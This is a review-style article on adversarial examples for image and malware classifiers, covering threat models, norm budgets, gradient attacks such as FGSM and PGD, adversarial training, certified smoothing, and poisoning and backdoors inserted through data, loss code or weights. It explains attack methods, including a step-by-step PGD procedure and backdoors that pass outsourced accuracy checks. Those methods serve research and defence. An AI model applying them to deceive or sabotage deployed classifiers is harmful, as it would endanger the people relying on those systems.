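# Threat models for adversarial examples: small input perturbations and attacks on the training objective

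## Threat models and the points at which an attacker can act

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best known are photographs that look ordinary to people but that image-recognition models misclassify, though the research began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could evade a simple spam filter by changing a few words, without making the message much harder to read. Interest grew enormously after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep neural networks with changes to images that people could hardly see.

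Much of the literature reserves the term "adversarial example" for inputs that differ only slightly from a natural one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses it more broadly, for any input that an attacker supplies, whatever it looks like. The wider field of adversarial machine learning also studies poisoning, in which an attacker interferes while the builder is still making the model.

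### Classifiers, loss and gradients

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label y from a fixed list, usually by computing a probability for each label. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses the example of a self-driving car's sign reader, with labels such as "stop" and "yield". The builder chooses the general form of the function, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, written θ. Training searches for values of θ that give few errors on a large collection of labeled examples. Test time is the period after training, when the finished model labels new inputs.

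The search uses the loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the model is. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each adjustable number increases. Developers train a model by taking the gradient with respect to its parameters and repeatedly changing each parameter slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the model's error. Many attacks are elaborations of this step.

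### Goal, knowledge and capability

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model states the defender's assumptions about these. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) regard it as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and argue that a claim of robustness without one is usually "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

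A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it specifies which changes an attacker may make. Suppose a company says only that its sign reader is robust, and a critic makes it fail by painting a stop sign black. If every change counts, this refutes the claim, but the same attack would refute it for any classifier. If the company can reply that it didn't mean that kind of change, it can say the same about every later attack, and no experiment can refute the claim. If the company instead claims that its sign reader is robust to an attacker who alters at most ten pixels, a critic can refute the claim by finding a change of ten or fewer pixels that makes the sign reader fail.

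The attacker's goal is commonly either untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as "yield sign" for a stop sign. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware author gains when a detector passes a malicious program as harmless, but gains little from the reverse. "Targeted" can have a different meaning in the poisoning literature. Biggio and Roli call an attack targeted when it aims at particular inputs, and "error-specific" when it aims at a particular wrong label.

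A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and knows how its defences work. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Attackers can also have partial knowledge. For example, one who knows roughly what kind of model they face can gather similar data, train a substitute model, craft inputs that fool it and try them on the real system. Biggio and Roli report that such inputs often fool the real system too.

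Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the defence completely. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. It holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about its design except a key. The principle allows a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

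White-box access is a strong assumption, and many real attackers don't have it. It is still useful to assume because a defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives a weaker one, but not necessarily the reverse. Biggio and Roli give an example from PDF malware detection. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear version, and they guessed that the nonlinearity protected it. But their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues evaded nonlinear classifiers of that type by following the gradient of the nonlinear function, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

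Capability covers what the attacker can control and by how much they can change it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes control over the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs and the source code. It also includes the ability to query the model, and a restriction called "label limit", under which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples they alter.

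A threat model can restrict how an attacker changes test inputs without limiting the size of the change. A malware author, for example, may rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage. Research on images mostly limits the size of the change, largely because a size limit is precise enough to compute with.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the attacker's change to the input, a list with one entry for each input value. The standard measures of its size belong to a family, the L_p norms:

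$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The L_2 norm (p = 2) is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As p goes to infinity, the formula approaches the largest absolute value among the entries, which is the L_infinity norm. L_0 is the number of nonzero entries, and it is commonly called a norm although it isn't strictly one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) adopted all three largely because earlier work had used them, and left the search for a good measure of distance to future research.

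A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible step is 1/255. If every value changes by eight steps, the L_infinity norm of the change is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L_2 norm is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, the L_infinity norm is 1 and the L_2 norm is √3, or about 1.73.

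| Change to the image | L_0 | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

A small change to every pixel and a large change to a single pixel can have nearly the same Euclidean length. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker's change may have. An L_infinity budget of 8/255 allows the small change to every pixel but not the large change to one, while an L_0 budget of 3 allows only the latter.

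A threat model therefore has to specify the norm as well as the size limit. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence that claims to withstand changes with an L_2 norm of up to 1.5. A critic who beats it with changes whose L_infinity norm is below 0.1 has learned something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim, because such a change to a 32 by 32 colour image can have an L_2 norm of up to 5.5, far above the claimed limit.

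### The two attack problems

At test time the builder has finished, and θ stays fixed. The attacker looks for the change, within the budget, that makes the loss on the correct label as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the label they want and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. For images, every pixel value must also stay between 0 and 1.

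*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the common attack algorithms as ways of approximating this maximum. The one that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With ε at 8/255, this produces the haze in the table. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Neither method is certain to find the worst change, because computing it exactly is infeasible for most models. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker searched badly.

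At training time the attacker moves before the parameters exist:

$$\max_{c \in C} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(c)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(c) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; J(\theta;\, c)$$

Here c is a corruption from the set C of corruptions the attacker can carry out. J is the training objective, the function the builder minimises, with the corruption in place. A is the attack objective, the attacker's score for the resulting model. The attacker first chooses c, then the builder fits the model to J in good faith, and the attacker receives the score. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation is nested inside another. The attacker can set A to the model's loss on clean data to ruin the model in general, or to a measure of how closely the model reproduces wrong labels of the attacker's choosing to cause specific mistakes.

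A small example shows how the nesting works. A builder estimates a single number θ by minimising the sum of squared distances to ten training values. Nine of them equal 1, and the attacker chooses the tenth, v, between 1 and 11. The best fit is the average, (9 + v)/10. To push θ as far as possible from 1, the estimate without tampering, the attacker picks v = 11, and the builder gets θ = 2. The attacker can affect θ only through the builder's fitting, which here turns a change of 10 in v into a change of 1 in θ.

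Neural networks have no such formula for the fitted parameters, so in principle the attacker must retrain the model every time they adjust the corruption. Biggio and Roli describe two ways to reduce this computation. The attacker can replace the inner problem with the conditions that hold at its solution, or compute the gradient by running the training steps in reverse. The bilevel form is still the usual starting point. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) applies it to models that predict quantities and assumes that the defender trains on every data point.

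Adversarial training, a defence, has a nested form as well, with the order of play reversed. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the builder solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the test-time attack, and the builder chooses θ in anticipation of it. In poisoning it is the attacker who anticipates the builder. Gilmer and colleagues count the order of moves among the rules of the game, since a defender who moves second can collect samples of the attack and train against them. That advantage is worth little to a builder who doesn't know that anyone has moved.

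The training objective J and the attack objective A are separate functions, though they are easy to confuse because an untargeted attacker at test time raises the same loss that the builder lowered. In poisoning, the builder can fit the corrupted data very well while the attacker gets the model they wanted, so a low training loss is not evidence that the data were clean. Attackers can also add terms to A that have no counterpart in J, such as a penalty for setting off a detector.

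### Corrupting the examples, the loss or the weights

The corruption c can stand for quite different kinds of access. A typical training objective is a sum over n examples,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

and an attacker can change the examples in the sum or the function L. They can also wait until training is over and overwrite θ, in which case the bilevel problem disappears, because the builder never fits anything to the corruption.

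Data poisoning means changing the training examples. The attacker may alter labels, inputs or both, and some methods leave every label correct. The attacker doesn't need to break in if the builder gathers data from outside. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) say in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that many builders have to do this because collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive. Poisoning is much harder when the data come from a source such as a secured camera. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) show in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that an attacker can in that case attack the code that computes the loss, leaving the builder's stored data unchanged.

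Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, instead edited the weights of a finished model. Others have attacked weights in a running computer's memory with Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of a memory chip. One such attack needs only one flipped bit, though *ROBBIN* (2026) calls such results unreliable because they typically reflect one lucky outcome on one device.

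The attacker's access also limits which goals make sense. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who outsources all training to another firm and checks the accuracy of the returned model. If a malicious firm ruined the model's general accuracy, the model would fail the check. A model with a backdoor could pass, because the backdoor changes its behaviour only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, and the model performs normally on the customer's ordinary test data.

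For predictive systems, the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues lists evasion and black-box evasion among attacks on deployed models, and data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label backdoors and model poisoning among attacks on training. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act (text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) names data poisoning, model poisoning and "adversarial examples or model evasion". The Act ties model poisoning to pre-trained components used in training, while NIST uses the term for any attack that gives the adversary control of the model's parameters.

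## The small-perturbation test on images and the reasons given for it

Work on spam and malware already limited how much an attacker could change, but there the limit reflected the drawbacks of the changes for the attacker. A spammer who rewrites too many words loses the sales pitch. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) expressed this as an optimisation problem. A detector computes a score g(x) and flags the file if the score is positive. The attacker looks for the file with the lowest score within a maximum distance of the original malicious one, and the distance should reflect the effort needed to make the changes.

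Their main test was on PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords, which mark the kinds of object embedded in a file. Objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting it, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions. With the detectors set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, linear detectors almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks looked much safer at first, but only because their scores were nearly flat in most places, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack had no direction to follow. Adding a term to the attack objective that pulled each file towards known harmless ones made the networks fail far more often.

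With photographs the small change took on a different meaning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the expectation that a change too small to see cannot alter what a picture shows, so a good classifier should ignore it. They searched for the smallest change r that would give an image x a wrong label l of their choosing:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

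They approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the network gave that label. This worked on every image they tried. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, to label various photographs as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

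In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes designed to cause errors reduced accuracy to 0% at a size of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%.

The altered digits often fooled other networks too. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data. They altered digits to fool one network, then enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of these digits, compared with 2.7% of digits altered by random noise of the same size. So the weakness wasn't specific to one training run or one set of examples.

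### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets that are extremely rare but spread so densely that almost every image is near one. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that the networks are too linear.

Take a linear classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose that a positive total means "cat". If an attacker adds a change η to the image x, the score becomes

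$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

An attacker with an L_infinity budget of ε lowers the score most by moving every value by ε in the direction opposite the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. Changing one value by the full budget shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but the attacker makes all the shifts point the same way, so they total 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. That is enough to remove the "cat" label from an image with a score of 0.5. If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Removing the label would then require a total almost 29 standard deviations from the average.

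The ratio between the two shifts is √3,072, or about 55. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would be about 388. These figures assume weights of equal magnitude, which give the largest ratio. In general, the ratio is the L_1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values) divided by their L_2 norm, and it is smaller when a few weights dominate.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that people build them from components that behave almost linearly, because these are easier to train. If this is enough to make networks vulnerable, the single step of the fast gradient sign method should fool them. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the method produced error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87% for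 a neural network. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it because an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

The method's success doesn't prove the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which the two lay on different pieces and the network was significantly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This rules out the strict form of the explanation, but a looser form may still hold, since Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for a single step to do about as well as many. The arithmetic above requires only that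 the gradient keep roughly the same direction over the distance the attacker moves.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

When the gradient does change direction within the budget, the smaller steps of projected gradient descent, or PGD, let the attacker correct course. Each step is the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

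where α is the step size and Π is the projection back inside the budget. For an L_infinity budget the attack goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range.
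5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out, and perhaps start again from another random point.

With a budget of 8, a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103, the step size is 2, and the gradient points up, it moves to 105, 107, and then 109, which step 4 cuts back to 108. By then the other values have changed too, so the gradient for this one may reverse, and the next step would then lower it to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have moved it straight to 108 and stopped.

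*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) traces the procedure to earlier attacks on PDF detectors and notes that later work used it on images. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that it is good at finding high-loss inputs. For several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points and found many separate peaks with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

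Adversarial training uses such an attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and the loss on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, and generated new altered digits as the model changed. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. As a control, they trained with random changes of the same size, and the error rate on digits altered by the attack stayed at 86% or above.

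These networks were trained and tested on the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed perturbation is large, a network trained this way fits the narrow set of examples that one step produces and has no robustness to PGD. They therefore trained against PGD. For each batch of images, they ran the attack on the current model and updated the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10 they used seven attack steps, so each update took eight gradient computations instead of one.

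Training this way might not lower the worst-case loss, because each update changes which attack is worst. Danskin proved that, for smooth functions, a small step against the gradient at the exact inner maximum does lower it. Neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem, and PGD doesn't find the exact maximum, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments. The networks had to be large, since small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

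On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training.

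That loss of about eight points is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models. The average gap in accuracy on unaltered images was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of the comparisons used an ordinary model with a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the same architecture. When only exact matches are counted, the gap on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

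*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites two explanations for why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some distributions of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Suppose a faint texture appears in most pictures of cats. Ordinary training uses the texture to improve accuracy. An attacker can erase it within the allowed perturbation, so adversarial training has to give it little weight, and the model misses cats it would have recognised by the texture.

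### What justifies the small-change test

Several arguments support testing classifiers this way, and Carlini and colleagues set out most of them. Some don't involve a real attacker.

The definition assumes that a small change doesn't alter the true label, so a change in the model's answer must be a mistake. This is hard to doubt for changes of one or two brightness steps, but it is false for large budgets. An attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, so the attack in that paper must have been weak. They also judged that some changes to MNIST digits with an L_2 norm of 4.5 could confuse people. The assumption therefore has to be checked for each budget and each kind of data. Its converse does not hold,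 because many large changes also preserve the label. The critique by Gilmer and colleagues starts from this point.

A better argument for the small-perturbation test is that it is precise enough to make claims of robustness testable. Two laboratories can attack the same model under the same limit on perturbation size and compare results. "Any change that a person would overlook" has no comparably precise definition. This is a reason to study the L_p ball as a well-posed problem, even if no attacker ever stays within it.

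A precise set also allows proofs. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, adversarial training gives no guarantee, because it only approximates the inner maximum. A certificate rules out every change up to a stated size, including changes that no existing attack would find. For large networks the usual method is randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues proposed as a provable defence and for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible bound. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with an L_2 norm below

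$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't swing far, however the underlying network behaves.

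In 2019 Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) raised this to 71% by first using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each noisy copy of the image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues used a smaller classifier and reached 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. They tested only 100 images, so the three-point gain over the 2022 result could be due to chance.

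A radius of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it changes each value by about a third of a brightness step, while the L_infinity budget of 4/255 that is common for ImageNet allows changes with an L_2 norm of up to 6.1. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation and is slightly uncertain, because the defender has to estimate the probabilities from samples. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give 2,000 runs of the model per image as an example of the computation needed, and Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000. A certificate shows only that the label is stable, so if the model misclassifies an image, it gives the same wrong label throughout the certified ball.

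Another argument is that random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly. In the MNIST comparison, for example, random noise sixteen times as large as the designed changes exposed only about half of the failures.

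However, the search can also miss failures, as the nearly flat scores of the PDF detectors show. A successful attack is also weak evidence of how often failures will occur without an attacker. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A model with adversarial examples near every image may still be reliable enough for a builder who is concerned about sensor noise and doesn't expect attacks. Even a perfect search covers only the set of changes it is given, so robustness to changes of 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to fog or a dirty lens.

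Small perturbations also matter scientifically, because an attacker can often use changes that people hardly notice to reduce a classifier's accuracy to random guessing, even though classifiers match or beat people on some image benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues conclude that people and machines make these decisions in fundamentally different ways, and propose robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. The gap in robustness is well established, but its size is harder to judge, because an attacker can compute the gradient of a network but not of a person, and because Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that some adversarial images also mislead people who see them only briefly.

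The most important argument for security concerns real attackers. Carlini and colleagues concede that a model that survives L_p attacks may not survive realistic ones, but hold that failing under L_p attacks "almost certainly" implies failing under realistic ones. This inference is valid if a realistic attacker can produce every input in the L_p ball, because the attacker can then produce any input in the ball that fools the model. Someone who uploads image files to an automatic filter that classifies them exactly as they arrive can do this, because they can set every pixel as they like.

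If R leaves out part of B, the inference can fail. For example, a PDF detector might flag any file with at least one embedded script, and each malicious file might contain exactly one. In a ball that allows one keyword to be added or removed, the attacker can remove the script, so the detector fails on every such file. A real attacker can't remove the script without disarming the file. They can only add content, which leaves the script in place, so the detector catches every file.

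That detector is artificial, and the real detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked failed even when the attack could only add keywords. But this restriction is normal for PDF malware, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*. Carlini and colleagues mention language models as another case where an attacker may not be able to set the model's input features directly, and they describe direct access to the features as a common and often unstated assumption. Where that assumption doesn't hold, the evaluator still has to check whether the attacker could build the input after an attack in the ball succeeds. Biggio and colleagues had put this requirement into the search by not letting any keyword count fall below its original value.

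## The altered stop sign and other cases the definition misses

In the PDF example, the ball contained files that no attacker could use. A norm ball also leaves out much of what real attackers can do. Papers on defences often give the example of a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wanted to cause a crash could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. None of this requires any knowledge of machine learning, and a sign lying on the ground fools the classifier from every angle and in any light. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual system.

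Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and some people wear shirts with road signs on them. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with missing and misread signs, however robust its classifier is. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that robustness to invisible changes was worth more errors on ordinary signs.

### What attackers are free to submit

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by the attacker's action space, the set of inputs the attacker may submit. Some attackers have to start from an input that someone else chose, while others can make one from scratch.

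| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that people cannot detect | No convincing example |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to people | A television advert that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
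| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or does a certain job | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get it past software that looks for copyrighted video. Viewers will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer has even more freedom, because they can write a new message for each attempt, which leaves no original to measure a distance from.

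The voice assistant example requires a listener who might become suspicious and a device that doesn't confirm the command aloud. Otherwise the attacker may as well play a strange noise, and the attack is unconstrained.

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which the attacker's change had to be indistinguishable from the original. Subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. The cases they examined from other researchers included a driver who subtly alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. But a person may review the photograph, so the driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate and makes it unreadable to people too.

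To see how much the action space matters, they attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained to withstand an L_infinity budget of 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels outside the digit's immediate surroundings. They also tried drawing a line across each image at a random angle, without using any information about the network's design or parameters. The median number of tries before the network made a mistake was six.

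These attacks don't refute Mądry and colleagues' claim, since the changes are far outside the budget. A larger budget wouldn't solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits.

### Why L_p distance is a poor measure of what people notice

Even if an attacker had to avoid notice, an L_p norm would be a poor way to express that requirement. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel, which is hard to see but usually has a large norm. Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 colour image is black and the right half is white. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. The L_infinity norm is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. The L_2 norm is √96, or about 9.8, while the largest L_2 norm possible within that budget is 1.74. An attacker with an L_2 budget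 of 9.8 could instead turn any 32 white pixels black, which is enough to draw a small figure.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) changed an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One change was almost invisible and had an L_2 norm of 24.3. The other removed the tennis ball, leaving a strawberry, and had a norm of only 23.2. A classifier that keeps its answer for every change with a norm up to 24.3 would still answer "tennis ball" after the ball was gone. Jacobsen and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat ambiguous, because the original photograph shows both objects.

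### When the true label changes inside the ball

The tennis ball illustrates what Jacobsen and colleagues call an invariance-based adversarial example, an input altered so that its true label changes but the model's answer does not. A classifier that gives every image the same label is completely vulnerable to these examples, even though it is perfectly robust to the usual kind, which change the model's answer without changing the true label.

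A less extreme case is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of almost 0.5 rarely change its prediction. But an attacker can add faint grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, and the classifier will erase them before classifying the digit.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an attack that makes such images without using the target model:

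1. Start with a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Take training digits with other labels, and rotate, shift, shear and resize them to find the version closest to the 8. This might be a 3.
3. For an L_0 attack, group the pixels that differ substantially into regions, and copy some of these regions to the 8. Use an image generator to judge which combination looks most like a real digit.
4. For an L_infinity attack, move every pixel towards the other digit by up to 0.3.

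The L_0 attack changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Forty people then labelled 100 images from each attack. At least 70% agreed on a new label for 48 of the L_0 images and 14 of the L_infinity images. Jacobsen and colleagues also report success rates of 55% and 21%, apparently because they counted the most common answer even when fewer than 70% gave it.

If an 8 is altered within the budget so that people read it as a 3, a classifier that is robust over the whole ball around the original must still label it an 8, which is wrong. This is a problem for the budget of 0.3, which was standard for MNIST. The usual test counts the original label as correct for every image in the ball, including images that most people would relabel.

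Jacobsen and colleagues also argue that robust training makes models more vulnerable to these attacks, but their results are mixed. On the successful L_0 images, an ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time, compared with 38% for a network built to withstand L_0 changes and 58% for another robust design. On the successful L_infinity images, the ordinary network was wrong every time, so the robust ones could not do worse. A follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), reports that robust models were much more vulnerable than standard ones. The attack also worked on certified models inside the certified radius, where the certificate guaranteed the wrong answer.

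MNIST is unusual because its images are so simple, and 0.3 is a large budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy there was only about 71%, while ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted formulas to the results. With artificial images as good as real ones, one formula for the loss is

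$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and E remains. This remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to choose better training settings and reached 73.7%, a record at the time. They estimated that scaling up to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

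Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, tried to label them. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one of the people chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

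On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly. They did not label the other 7,371 test images, but if they had labelled all of those correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the formulas. The match is suggestive, but both numbers are rough. Any mistakes on the other images would lower the figure. The people also mislabelled some of the unaltered photographs, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. And the attack was designed to fool the network, so 90.46% does not estimate how accurate people would be if someone could attack them directly.

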